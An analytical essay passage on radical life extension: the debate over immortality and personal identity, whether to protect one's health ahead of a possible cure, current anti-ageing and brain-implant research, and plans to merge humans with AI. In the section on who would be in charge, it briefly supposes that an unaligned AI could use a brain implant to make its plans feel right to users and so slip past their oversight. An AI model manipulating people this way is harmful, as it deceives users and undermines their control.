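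Fischer's reply works well against the claim that boredom is inevitable. A defender of Williams could still say that enjoying every dinner might not give a person a reason to go on living. That seems too strict, because plenty of people who have retired and finished their great projects want to live for the sake of ordinary days. Fischer also points out that ordinary lives have boring stretches, and nobody concludes that 80 years are too many. It would therefore be unfair to demand that a longer life never be dull.

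The play also biases the case against a long life. Makropulos had to hide her age and watch everyone she knew grow old and die, and little in her world was new to her. If everyone had the elixir, she could have kept her friends, and some of them would have spent the centuries writing new music for her to sing.

Gorman reads Williams in a way meant to avoid the complaint about double standards, but thinks that even the best version of Williams's argument proves less than Williams wanted. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, although nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) is more sceptical still, and holds that neither Williams nor his opponents have firm grounds for their claims. That caution is sensible, because the longest human life on record lasted 122 years and no one can learn much about a person's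 fourth century by imagining it.

Much of this debate concerns living for ever, but a life of 1,400 years would end. Many philosophers have argued that an immortal life wouldn't be a human life, because human lives are finite by nature. Tsuruta rejects that argument in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*. Even if it is sound, it doesn't apply to people with a yearly death risk of 0.07%, since they would all die eventually.

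Gorman's bet also looks better if people can stop the treatment. An aligned superintelligence would presumably not force anyone to continue, so a person who became bored at 342 could refuse further treatment, as Makropulos did. They would have lived about 260 years longer than most people do now. By Williams's own account, dying at 80 with categorical desires left would have been a misfortune. His argument therefore supports a right to stop treatment more strongly than it supports never starting. Stopping might be hard, though. Makropulos seeks out the formula because she is afraid to die, and other people could also be too frightened to stop, even if they were too bored to enjoy life.

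### Becoming someone else slowly

Change may be a bigger problem than boredom. Over many centuries, a person could lose almost all psychological connectedness with her younger self, yet remain psychologically continuous with that self through an overlapping chain of connections.

Suppose the student loses a fifth of her remaining direct mental links to any earlier time every decade. After a century she has about 11% of her links to herself at 25. After two centuries she has about 1%, and after four she has practically none. Yet she always keeps four-fifths of her links to herself ten years earlier, so an unbroken chain of links still connects her to herself at 25.

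The philosopher David Lewis described a similar case using Methuselah, who lived for 969 years according to the Bible. In Lewis's version, new memories replaced the old ones until Methuselah had lost all connection with his youth. Lewis thought that a person's stages must all be directly connected, so he concluded that such a life would contain more than one person. On most psychological-continuity views, Methuselah would be one person throughout. He would also be one person on the organism view, because the same animal would be alive the whole time.

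So on most views the student would survive. But she can still doubt that she has much reason to care about a woman of 900 who remembers nothing of her and shares none of her aims. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people may reasonably care less about their own future when they will be less closely connected with it. If the student's concern faded as fast as her links to her later self, she would in effect discount her future by about 2.2% a year. An average of 1,400 years would then count for about 43 present years. In Bostrom's simplest model, with 40 years as the alternative, the highest risk worth taking would drop from 97% to about 51%.

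He treats discounting as a plain preference for getting good things sooner, which some philosophers consider irrational. Fading connectedness would be a better reason to discount, because it concerns the student's relation to the person who gets the extra years, not just how long she has to wait.

Williams himself gave a reason to doubt that concern should fade like this. In an earlier essay, he imagined someone learning that he will be tortured tomorrow, and then that he will lose all his memories first. Most people would still be terrified, and the second piece of news might even make the fear worse. If it makes sense to dread pain that one will feel after forgetting everything, it may also make sense to look forward to pleasure that one will feel after forgetting everything. A strict follower of Parfit could call this fear a mistake, but it is very hard to give up.

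A person's character also changes greatly over an ordinary life. A girl of seven may want to live so that she can drive trains and keep a pony. At 50 she is a tax lawyer who wants neither and remembers only a few scenes from that year. Few people would say the girl had no reason to want to grow up. Fischer thinks people can accept large changes in themselves if the changes come about in the right way, for example through experience and reflection. The lawyer developed her interests one at a time and had reasons for each, unlike someone who wakes up one morning with another person's personality.

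Better medicine might also slow the fading of memories. A person could still remember her sister's wedding 500 years later and take up the cello at 480. Williams's dilemma leaves little room for this, because his two cases are a character that stays fixed and one that changes until the old desires are gone. Most people change some of their interests while keeping many of their attachments, and longer lives might give them more time to do both.

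The student also never has to choose all 1,400 years at once. At 25 she has strong reasons to want to reach 60. At 60 she will be closely connected to the woman she will be at 90 and have strong reasons to want those years too. The same could be true at 600, even if by then she has forgotten medical school.

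## Deciding today whether to protect one's health

A treatment that gives people 1,400 years of life can't help anyone who dies before it arrives. The medical student therefore has to decide now whether to keep running, sleeping eight hours a night and wearing a bicycle helmet, without knowing when a superintelligence will come or whether it will be aligned. The usual argument for not bothering with these habits rests partly on the chance that it won't be aligned.

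*Are healthy choices effective for improving live expectancy anymore?*, the forum post that argued for the care claim, says that in most futures either a cure would undo the damage or an unaligned AI would kill her anyway. Her habits would affect how long she lives in only two futures. In one, nobody builds human-level AI, nobody cures ageing and no catastrophe happens. In the other, a cure exists but regulators keep it from most people. The poster thought both were unlikely.

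Most of the people who replied disagreed. One pointed out that many bad habits raise the risk of dying at every age, so they can kill someone before any of these futures arrives. The poster had assumed that if there would be a cure, it would come in their lifetime. Another, who was already old, guessed that medicine would begin to outrun ageing around 2050. They thought they were more likely to die of natural causes before then than to be killed by AI, but that the reverse was probably true for a 20-year-old.

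It is also unclear what the student would gain by neglecting her health. One respondent might have skipped some sleep and exercise if superintelligence were due next month and there were something urgent to prepare, but couldn't think of anything that would make them healthier for the next few years and less healthy in the long run. Running and sleep benefit the student now as well as in her seventies. The argument mainly weakens the case for habits that take a little effort now and bring benefits decades later, such as putting on sunscreen or eating less salt.

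### What a cure adds to the stakes

The forum post counts the futures in which health matters, but not how much it matters in each. If the student dies at 70, she may lose 15 years in a world that never cures ageing, but centuries if a cure comes two years after her death. So the prospect of a cure can make good habits more valuable even if it makes them less likely to matter.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a man of 40. He thinks there is a 45% chance of a cure in 10 years, a 25% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, a 15% chance of a cure in 50 years and a 15% chance of no cure in his lifetime. Good habits raise his chance of living to see the early cure only from 97% to 98%, because most people of 40 reach 50 anyway. They raise his chance of living to see the late cure, when he would be 90, from 20% to 30%. If no cure comes, they give him six more years.

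He calculates the expected gain in each future by multiplying the chance of that future by the difference his habits make and the number of years at stake. If the early cure is worth 1,400 years, the expected gain from it is 0.45 × 0.01 × 1,400 = 6.3 years.

| Future | Chance | What good habits do | Expected gain if a cure is worth 1,400 years | Expected gain if a cure is worth 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
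| Cure in 10 years | 45% | Survival to the cure rises from 97% to 98% | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe | 25% | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cure in 50 years | 15% | Survival to the cure rises from 20% to 30% | 21 | 0.9 |
| No cure | 15% | Six more years of life | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100% | | 28.2 | 2.1 |

In a world with no prospect of a cure and no risk of catastrophe, the same habits would give him six years. If a cure is worth 1,400 years, he has almost five times as much reason to look after himself as his grandfather had. If it is worth 60, he has about a third as much. The point at which the two worlds are equal comes from solving

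(0.45 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10) × L + 0.9 = 6

where L is the number of years a cure is worth. The answer is about 260.

The answer therefore depends on how much the years after a cure are worth to him now. Two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether AI makes health more or less important. Someone who thinks a life is complete at 90, or who cares little about a distant self with none of his memories, will put L well below 260. Discounting future years has the same effect. Suppose the man counts each year as worth 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom tried, and the six extra years would start at 80. His habits are then worth about half a present year, compared with 1.6 in the world without a cure. Any discount rate above roughly 0.3% a year reverses the result for 1,400 years.

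Even so, none of these assumptions reduces the gain to zero, so the care claim is false for this man. Half an hour of exercise a day for 40 years adds up to about ten months. An expected gain of 2.1 years makes up for that time, even if he hates every minute and the exercise does nothing for his mood.

### Letting tiny chances decide everything

Some people put the stakes far higher than 1,400 years. Stars will shine for trillions of years, and a person still alive when humans settle other galaxies might get a share of them. Calculations with rewards that large soon lead to absurd conclusions. If a cure were worth a billion years, a precaution that raised the man's chance of reaching it by one in a million would be worth 1,000 years, far more than the rest of his ordinary life. A long drive to see a friend carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the calculation implies that he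 should stop making such visits.

*Immortalism* uses similar reasoning to give more cheerful advice, which is to find meaning in the effort to defeat death. It argues that the reward is extreme if death is avoidable, and that the worst outcome is still a very meaningful life. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they would gain infinitely if he exists and lose little if he doesn't. But some people would lose more than a little by taking the bet, such as a woman who would rather spend her evenings with her children than on defeating death. There may also be tiny chances of enormous losses, such as living for centuries under an AI that treats people badly, and nobody knows how to weigh these against tiny chances of enormous gains.

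The man of 40 doesn't need this kind of reasoning, because the probability that his habits decide whether he reaches a cure is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 2%. People insure their houses against smaller risks. He would be consistent if he went to the gym for a 2% chance of a very long life but refused to stop driving for a one-in-a-million chance of a vastly longer one. Philosophers have not settled where he should draw the line between such chances.

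A more careful attempt to show that a person's distant future matters comes from Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*. They ask when most of the years a person can expect to live lie more than a century away. They suppose that a successful anti-ageing treatment would leave people with a 0.13% risk of dying each year, the American rate at about age 30, which gives an average of about 770 years. Of these, a person can expect to live about 94 in the first century and 676 afterwards. Without the treatment, she can expect 50 more years, all in the first century. If q is the chance that the treatment works for her, the later years outnumber the earlier ones when

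676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

This simplifies to 632q > 50, so q only has to be above about 8%. The man in the example has about a 47% chance of being alive when a cure comes, so most of his expected years are more than a century away.

There is little he could usefully do about the distant future yet. If he reaches 140 in good health, he can start planning for age 300 then. Nearly everything that would affect those years can wait, except staying alive and avoiding damage that no later medicine could undo.

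Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider the stronger claim that the distant future matters so much that people can often ignore the short-term effects of their actions. They set the threshold for this at 10,000 times as many expected years after the first century as during it. Even a cure for ageing that was certain to work would provide only about seven times as many. To reach the threshold, people would need a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less, or something else, such as many uploaded copies. A cure for ageing alone therefore doesn't give anyone a good reason to treat the next few decades as unimportant.

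### How soon a cure could come

Leaders of AI companies expect rapid progress. Steele quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicts that AI will "compress" 50 to 100 years of progress by human biologists into 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, thinks ending disease may be possible within the next decade or so.

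*'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for ambitious forecasts, expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity around 2032. This is the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year for every year that passes, so a woman with 30 years left would still have at least 30 a year later. Kurzweil expects this because computers will be able to screen millions of molecules and simulate much of the biology that researchers now study slowly in laboratories. He accepts that people would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

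People could reach escape velocity through a series of advances rather than a single cure for ageing, as long as each advance comes in time to stop whatever would have killed them next. Steele imagines someone saved by the polio vaccine as a child in the 1950s, by statins in the 2000s and by a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. Some recent results could belong to such a series. In one trial, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. A personalised vaccine has also done well against melanoma, a skin cancer.

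At present, though, people gain only a couple of months of life expectancy a year, so the pace would have to increase about sixfold. The newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths, discussing research in the journal *Nature Aging*, notes that gains have instead slowed since 1990. Outside the poorest countries, most of the easy gains, such as preventing children's deaths, have already happened. Further large gains would have to come from keeping old people alive longer.

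The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan doubts that this can go very far without a new kind of medicine. In *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, he points out that life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years, but that nobody has lived past 120 since Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997. Natural selection favours genes that help an animal to reproduce, even if the same genes harm it later. Genes that prevent cancer in youth, for example, can contribute to ageing afterwards. To extend life far beyond Calment's age, researchers would have to change the biology of ageing. This makes Amodei's forecast less reassuring than it sounds, since a century of ordinary medical progress, however quickly it happened, might let many more people reach 95 without letting anyone reach 150.

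Ramakrishnan doesn't think ageing is fixed by a general law, because mice live for about two years and bowhead whales for centuries, although both are made of the same chemical building blocks. The difficulty is changing ageing in people who are already adults.

Researchers have begun testing cellular reprogramming, which aims to make old cells behave like young ones, in people. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) described the trial as a landmark for cellular reprogramming. ER-100 carries instructions for three proteins that switch on genes normally active in embryos. Patients take an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to turn the instructions on. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who helped to invent it, told National Geographic's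 *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) that the eye was "a great place to start". He hopes a treatment that restores cells there will eventually work throughout the body.

The first results came in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that the treatment appeared safe in three people and that two showed early signs of better vision. According to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), these patients received the lowest dose, and the results come from day 56, so nobody knows whether the improvement will last once they stop taking the antibiotic. The trial will include at most 18 people. Its first phase tests only safety and could last five years. The result is exciting for people with glaucoma, but rejuvenating the whole body is still a long way off.

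Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico discovered with AI, is further along, in the final stage of trials for a lung disease that mostly affects older people. Six "ageing clocks", programs that estimate biological age from proteins in the blood, all gave younger readings for patients who had taken the drug, by up to six years. But Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, stresses that it is hard to separate an effect on ageing from the effect of treating the disease. Lung disease may raise the clocks' estimates, in which case a drug that only helped the lungs would also lower them.

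In Negrin Ochoa's *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes...* (2026), Alex Zhavoronkov calls the idea that AI is about to double human lifespans "absolute nonsense", though as someone who helps to run Insilico he has every reason to be optimistic. He says no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life (presumably he means by slowing ageing, since antibiotics save lives). If regulators approve rentosertib, he expects to need another decade to prove that it works against ageing.

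That decade shows why medicine could stay slow even if AI became brilliant at biology. An AI can find and check a proof within days, but researchers ordinarily have to wait 20 years to learn whether a drug helps people of 60 to reach 80. Reliable ageing clocks would shorten the wait, but nobody yet knows what the rentosertib readings mean. Prizes may help too. University of Utah Health's *A New Chapter in Healthy Aging* (2026) describes a $101 million competition for treatments that keep people healthy as they age, with an independent centre to check the finalists' results. A superintelligence might also simulate the human body well enough to skip most trials, though people would have to trust the simulation before they took the drug.

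Doubts about how soon a cure will come make good habits more important, as long as one comes eventually. Suppose the man of 40 swaps his probabilities for an early and a late cure, so that the early one has a 15% chance and the late one 45%. If a cure is worth 1,400 years, his expected gain from good habits rises from 28 years to 66. If he instead agrees with Kurzweil and shifts all the probability of a late cure to the early one, the gain falls to about nine years. Someone who expects a cure by 2036 therefore has slightly less reason to limit salt than someone who expects it in 2076. But a person who neglects their health because they expect an early cure can't undo those years of bad habits if it comes late.

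### What to protect first

If future medicine can repair nearly everything, it makes sense to worry most about what it can't repair, most obviously death. *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a young person who expects a cure should care above all about avoiding sudden death, such as in a car crash. A slow death might be less final, because preserving the brain could give the patient another chance. The post adds that healthy eating could still matter a great deal if it prevents heart attacks, which can kill without warning.

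This changes the usual order of priorities for young people. Accidents, suicide and homicide make up about 58% of the risk of death for Americans between 15 and 44, according to *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. It advises against motorcycles, binge drinking and driving while tired, and recommends looking after one's mental health. A 35-year-old motorcyclist might think he is risking 45 years of life, but if medicine is about to extend his life, he could be risking several times as many. Wearing a helmet and sleeping well before a long drive may improve the student's chances of survival more than eating extra vegetables would.

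The brain is the one organ that medicine can't simply replace. A surgeon could replace the student's heart or kidneys and she would wake up with the same memories and plans. Researchers can already grow brain cells, and Steele mentions late-stage trials of such cells in people with Parkinson's disease. But a new neuron doesn't bring back what the old one helped to store, because memories seem to depend largely on the pattern of connections between neurons, which a person's experiences have shaped over decades. If a disease destroys that pattern, even a perfect supply of new cells may not restore the memories.

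ER-100 has a milder version of the same limit. It works on nerve cells that are failing but still alive, since dead ones are very hard to replace. An aligned superintelligence could perhaps regrow the missing cells in the optic nerve and connect them correctly, because healthy eyes are wired in broadly similar ways. But no other brain contains the student's memory of her first day at medical school, so the AI couldn't restore it this way. It could use her photographs and her friends' accounts to give her convincing memories, which might be accurate, but much of what she had never told anyone would be gone.

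Some memories that a patient with dementia can't recall may still exist, and better medicine might recover them. But nobody knows how much survives at each stage of the disease, which is a good reason not to rely on recovering them.

On the organism view of identity, the student would survive severe dementia and a later cure, though she might know almost nothing about her earlier life. But Gustafsson and Kosonen explain that if psychological continuity is what matters in survival, an outcome is as bad as death for a person unless it includes someone psychologically continuous with her. A cure that came after this continuity was lost could restore the student's body to health without sparing her a loss as bad as death.

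People can do a lot to lower the risk. In 2024 the Lancet Commission on dementia estimated that 14 factors account for about 45% of dementia cases worldwide. Hearing loss and high cholesterol contribute about 7% each, head injuries 3%, and smoking, physical inactivity and high blood pressure about 2% each. The total is an estimate for whole populations, and it assumes that the factors cause dementia rather than merely accompany it. It also includes factors the student can hardly change, such as air pollution and how much schooling she had as a child, so she can't cut her own risk by 45% by living well.

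Strokes seem to be even more preventable. INTERSTROKE, a 2016 study of about 27,000 people in 32 countries, linked about 90% of strokes to ten factors that people can change, and high blood pressure alone to nearly half. The study compared people who had strokes with people who didn't, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

The best evidence that treatment itself protects the brain comes from randomised trials. In a trial of almost 34,000 people in rural China, which Jiang He and colleagues published in 2025, village doctors treated high blood pressure intensively in some villages, while people in other villages received the usual care. After four years, the villages with intensive treatment had 15% fewer cases of dementia. The effect is modest, but it comes from cheap, existing drugs, and four years is short for a disease that develops over decades.

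Most of what protects the heart also protects the brain, which needs healthy blood vessels, so putting the brain first changes daily life less than one might expect. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum once decided to take more care of his brain than of the rest of his body, because he expected medicine to fix other problems more easily. In practice, he ate fewer refined carbohydrates and exercised more, much as a cardiologist would have advised. Putting the brain first makes the most difference for things that other health advice tends to neglect, such as getting a hearing aid early or giving up boxing.

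### Putting off life for the sake of a cure

A person who takes all this seriously can make the opposite mistake and treat the years before a cure only as preparation for it. The man of 40 has about a 2% chance that his habits will decide whether he reaches a cure. If he gives up wine, travel and late evenings with friends purely to reach it, the sacrifice will almost certainly make no difference to whether he does. A small sacrifice could still be worth making, but giving up most of what he enjoys about being 40 is much harder to justify.

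Money spent on longevity has other uses. *An analogy between longtermism and lifespan extension* compares a person who spends on living longer rather than living better now to a society that spends on the distant future rather than its present problems. One reply pointed out that the money could also go to charity, or give someone the freedom to work on the world's important problems. Someone worried about AI might use it to help prevent the catastrophe that the 40-year-old man gives a 25% chance. The cheapest precautions, such as walking, not smoking and treating high blood pressure, are also among those with the best evidence, so he needn't spend much.

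*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises people to take the family trip to Italy now. If AI goes well, they will probably be so rich by 2040 that the money they saved by staying at home will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. It also suggests that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to save it until after 2050. This is sound advice about one holiday but risky as a rule for a whole income. One commenter argued for saving as much as possible, because people may lose their jobs long before anyone shares the wealth with them. The forecast could also be wrong, which would leave a couple who had spent their pension poor in old age.

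Its advice on children carries a similar risk. It advises against rushing to have them, on the grounds that fertility medicine will make pregnancy in one's forties roughly as routine in the 2030s as it is for women in their thirties today. This advice could keep some people from settling for the wrong partner. But a woman who waits for a treatment that doesn't arrive may lose the chance to have children, whereas one who runs less because she expects a cure usually loses a small part of her health. People should therefore rely less on a predicted date for a breakthrough the more they would regret the permanent loss they risk by waiting.

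For the same reason, the student should probably see more of her grandmother. People now in their eighties and nineties are the least likely to live until a cure arrives. If the student lives to 200, she can climb in the Andes at 90, but she may have only a few more years to ask her grandmother what she was like at 25.

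## Brain implants and the plan to merge with AI

The student has good reason to protect her brain until medicine can repair it. Some of the people building AI want to connect human brains to it, so that humans can keep up as it improves. So far, the companies working on this have produced implants that let paralysed people control computers.

### What implants can do now

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, first put an implant into a person in January 2024. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. In *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from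 nearby neurons.

When Arbaugh tries to move his hand, those neurons still fire, but the signal never reaches his muscles. Software learns which patterns of firing go with which movements and moves a cursor to match. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials by November 2026, when US regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

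Engineers measure the speed of a brain implant's link to a computer in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picks the right square out of 1,024 every second sends ten bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford study, three volunteers reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claim that a participant called Nick passed ten within his first week. An able-bodied person using a mouse reaches eight to ten.

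Paradromics, a rival company, advertises a much higher rate in *Think Fast*, over 200 bits per second, but it tested the device on sheep. The figure measures how much information the device can read from a brain, and a person may not be able to decide what to send that quickly.

Neuralink's own figures also need some caution. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter, complained in December 2026 that the company had yet to produce a peer-reviewed paper on its human trials. Some threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain after surgery, and Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% of his electrodes were working. In January 2026, the company said that none of its participants had had a serious adverse event caused by the device, according to a Reuters report on Radio USA.

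BrainGate, an older academic programme, has a longer safety record. Mass General counts 68 device-related problems, six of them serious, among BrainGate's 14 participants up to the end of 2021. None of the 12 who stayed in the trial for more than a year had a first-year complication that killed them, left them permanently more disabled or forced surgeons to remove the implant.

Implants can also give people back a way to talk. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Few people could still understand his speech. An implant with 256 electrodes recorded his brain activity as he tried to speak, and software turned it into text with about 97% accuracy, using a 125,000-word vocabulary. A computer then read the words aloud in a voice like his old one.

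Every thread in the brain displaces some tissue, so several companies are looking for gentler methods. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has $252 million but is still at an early stage of research, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. In its launch post, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, the company proposes to "connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes" and to use ultrasound. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery. Neuralink has also patented an interface made of living neurons, which would grow into the brain from its surface. A camera or electrodes would read these cells and light would send signals to them,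 according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026).

Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains why a company might prefer ultrasound to electrodes. Active neurons receive more blood, and ultrasound waves scatter off red blood cells, so a scanner can map activity across the whole brain. Aleph, which sells the ultrasound alternative, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to move a cursor but too little to follow thoughts that involve many regions. But ultrasound detects activity late, because blood flow takes a second or more to respond when neurons fire.

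### From moving a cursor to adding intelligence

The people in these trials already know what they want to do or say, and the implant carries the message past an injury. To make someone more intelligent, a device would have to send useful information into the brain.

Devices can already do this for the senses. Cochlear implants have given some hearing to more than a million people by stimulating the auditory nerve, whose fibres are arranged by pitch. Nobody knows of a similar layout for knowledge of chemistry or good judgement about people, which depend on connections spread across the brain.

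The closest experiments so far concern memory. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful memorising, then stimulated the region with similar patterns. The patients' recall improved by about a third. The stimulation helped them store what they had seen but didn't give them new knowledge.

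A fast link might not add much intelligence even if engineers could build it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in the journal Neuron that people think and act at about ten bits per second, whether typing, talking or playing video games, although their senses take in about a billion. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at the same ten bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead. If they are right, Nick has already reached that limit, and a better implant would have to change how he thinks as well as how he communicates.

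Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown they are safe, according to Contrary Research. An aligned superintelligence might solve the scientific problems, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted the result.

### Why Musk, Altman and Kurzweil want to merge

Musk's main worry is that people communicate with computers too slowly. He has said for years that people with phones are already partly machine, but that they communicate with the digital part through their thumbs, which are slow. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he compared a fast AI talking to a human to a human talking to a tree. He thinks such an AI would struggle to follow what people collectively want, and that a faster link would help keep it aligned with them. Even if AI turns out to be friendly, he expects people without the link to fall behind.

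Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people are unlikely to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge more closely with machines.

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman argues that merging would prevent conflict, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else" and thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity. He feared that humans would otherwise be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

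Altman also thought the merge had begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. Its forms would include electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. Hudson (2017) replied on his own blog, in *We're not in the merge*, that it hadn't started and that the idea assumes machines will want to bring people with them. Altman's definition is also too loose to support his argument. If using a phone counts as merging, the merge has clearly begun, but it does nothing to stop a war between humans and machines. Human history also shows that belonging to the same species doesn't guarantee peace.

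Ray Kurzweil is more interested in what people could become. He thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, works by recognising patterns in patterns, and that tiny devices could connect it to an artificial extension in the cloud. Our ancestors' brains grew larger and they eventually invented art and science, so he expects further growth to bring things nobody can yet imagine. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would read and stimulate neurons, controlled by a magnetic cap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him as saying, "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain." Subsense has so far experimented only on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

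### Who would be in charge?

A faster link gives a person more control only if slow communication was limiting that control. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a second on the student's behalf, and she needs ten seconds to think about each one she reviews. She can review one in 10,000. If an implant cuts the time she takes to answer from two seconds to none, she still needs ten seconds to think.

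The AI could show her only the most important decisions, but then her control would depend heavily on how it chooses them. If a government minister signs whatever her civil servants put in front of her, they may be running the department, however quickly she can give her consent.

If a brain implant can send signals into the brain, an unaligned AI could use it to make its plans feel right to the user, which would be much harder through a keyboard. An aligned AI would act on the user's values however slowly they typed, so the implant would add little safety. It could still help an AI that tried to serve the user but misunderstood them. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that brain interfaces will rely on AI that can "interpret intent", and such a system might detect that the user was uneasy about a plan before they could explain why. But people often don't know what they want,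 and a faster connection wouldn't resolve their confusion.

Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI that was part of a person would have motives more closely tied to that person's than any that engineers could program. He also asks whether connecting to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it. This is doubtful, since an alcoholic may be unable to control his craving even though it is part of his own brain.

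The best reply is an analogy with the brain. Musk often points out that the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, an older set of structures involved in hunger, fear and desire, yet spends much of its time serving those drives. An AI layer might serve both of them in the same way. The brain does show that a clever part can serve a simpler one, but the cortex and limbic system evolved together over hundreds of millions of years, and neither can survive without the other. Engineers would have to make the AI layer serve the brain as reliably, which is the alignment problem again.

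Kurzweil's version may not need such loyalty, because the extra cortex he imagines has no goals of its own. The student would have more to think with and would still do the thinking herself. But he also predicted in 2005 that the biological part of people's intelligence would become "of increasingly little consequence". If nearly all of her thinking eventually happens in the machine, it is less clear that she is still the one doing it.

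### Could merging be suicide?

The American philosopher Susan Schneider argued in the Financial Times in 2019 that merging with AI could amount to suicide. One reason she gave is that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If chips replaced the parts of the brain responsible for it, a person's experience might end while her body kept talking. Another is that the resulting mind, even if conscious, might be a different person.

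Her argument applies to the long-term plan, not to Arbaugh, whose implant was added to a working brain. Because AI keeps improving, people who merged with it to keep up would need repeated upgrades, and their remaining biological tissue would increasingly be the slowest part of the system. By Musk's reasoning, they would eventually have a motive to replace all of it. Schneider doesn't claim to know at what point the person would die. She thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution, because people would be betting their lives on an unsettled philosophical question.

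In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (*Philosophy*, 2024), Weir argues that the plan to merge with AI is incoherent. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, claim that people should want to become nonbiological because they will live longer and better lives. They also claim that people can survive the change because a person is just a pattern of memories, values and other traits, which the technology would preserve. Weir thinks these two claims depend on incompatible views of personal identity.

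He gives the example of a "hemisphere upgrade", in which silicon circuits replace half of a patient's brain. The person who wakes up has many of the patient's traits. Most people feel that this person must either be the patient or not. But if a person is a pattern, the answer depends on how much of the pattern has to remain, and people have to set that threshold somewhat arbitrarily. Derek Parfit concluded that nothing very important could depend on such a choice. If he was right, it shouldn't matter much to the patient whether the person who wakes up is her, as long as that person carries on enough of her mental life.

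The dilemma for transhumanists is then as follows:

1. Either a person is just a pattern, or her identity is a further fact beyond any pattern.
2. If she is just a pattern, she may be able to survive merging, but her own survival doesn't matter in the way people think.
3. If her identity is a further fact, her survival matters a great deal, but nobody has a good reason to think that she would survive merging.
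4. So in neither case does she have the usual reason to merge, which is that she will live on to enjoy it.

One reply is to reject the second premise. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about solids with six square faces. When she learns that they are the same thing, she should start to value those solids rather than stop loving cubes. In the same way, a person who learns that she is a pattern might start to value the pattern. Weir answers that someone who treasures amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably care less about it when she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

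Weir's answer is fair, but people value their own future for many reasons, and only some of these resemble belief in magic. What Williams called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, don't depend on having an indivisible soul. The pattern view also applies to ordinary survival from one day to the next as much as it does to survival through an implant. If merging preserved the pattern as well as a night's sleep does, surviving it would be worth about as much as surviving the night. This reply preserves the case for modest implants but gives less support to the more ambitious plan, because becoming a superintelligence would change the pattern enormously.

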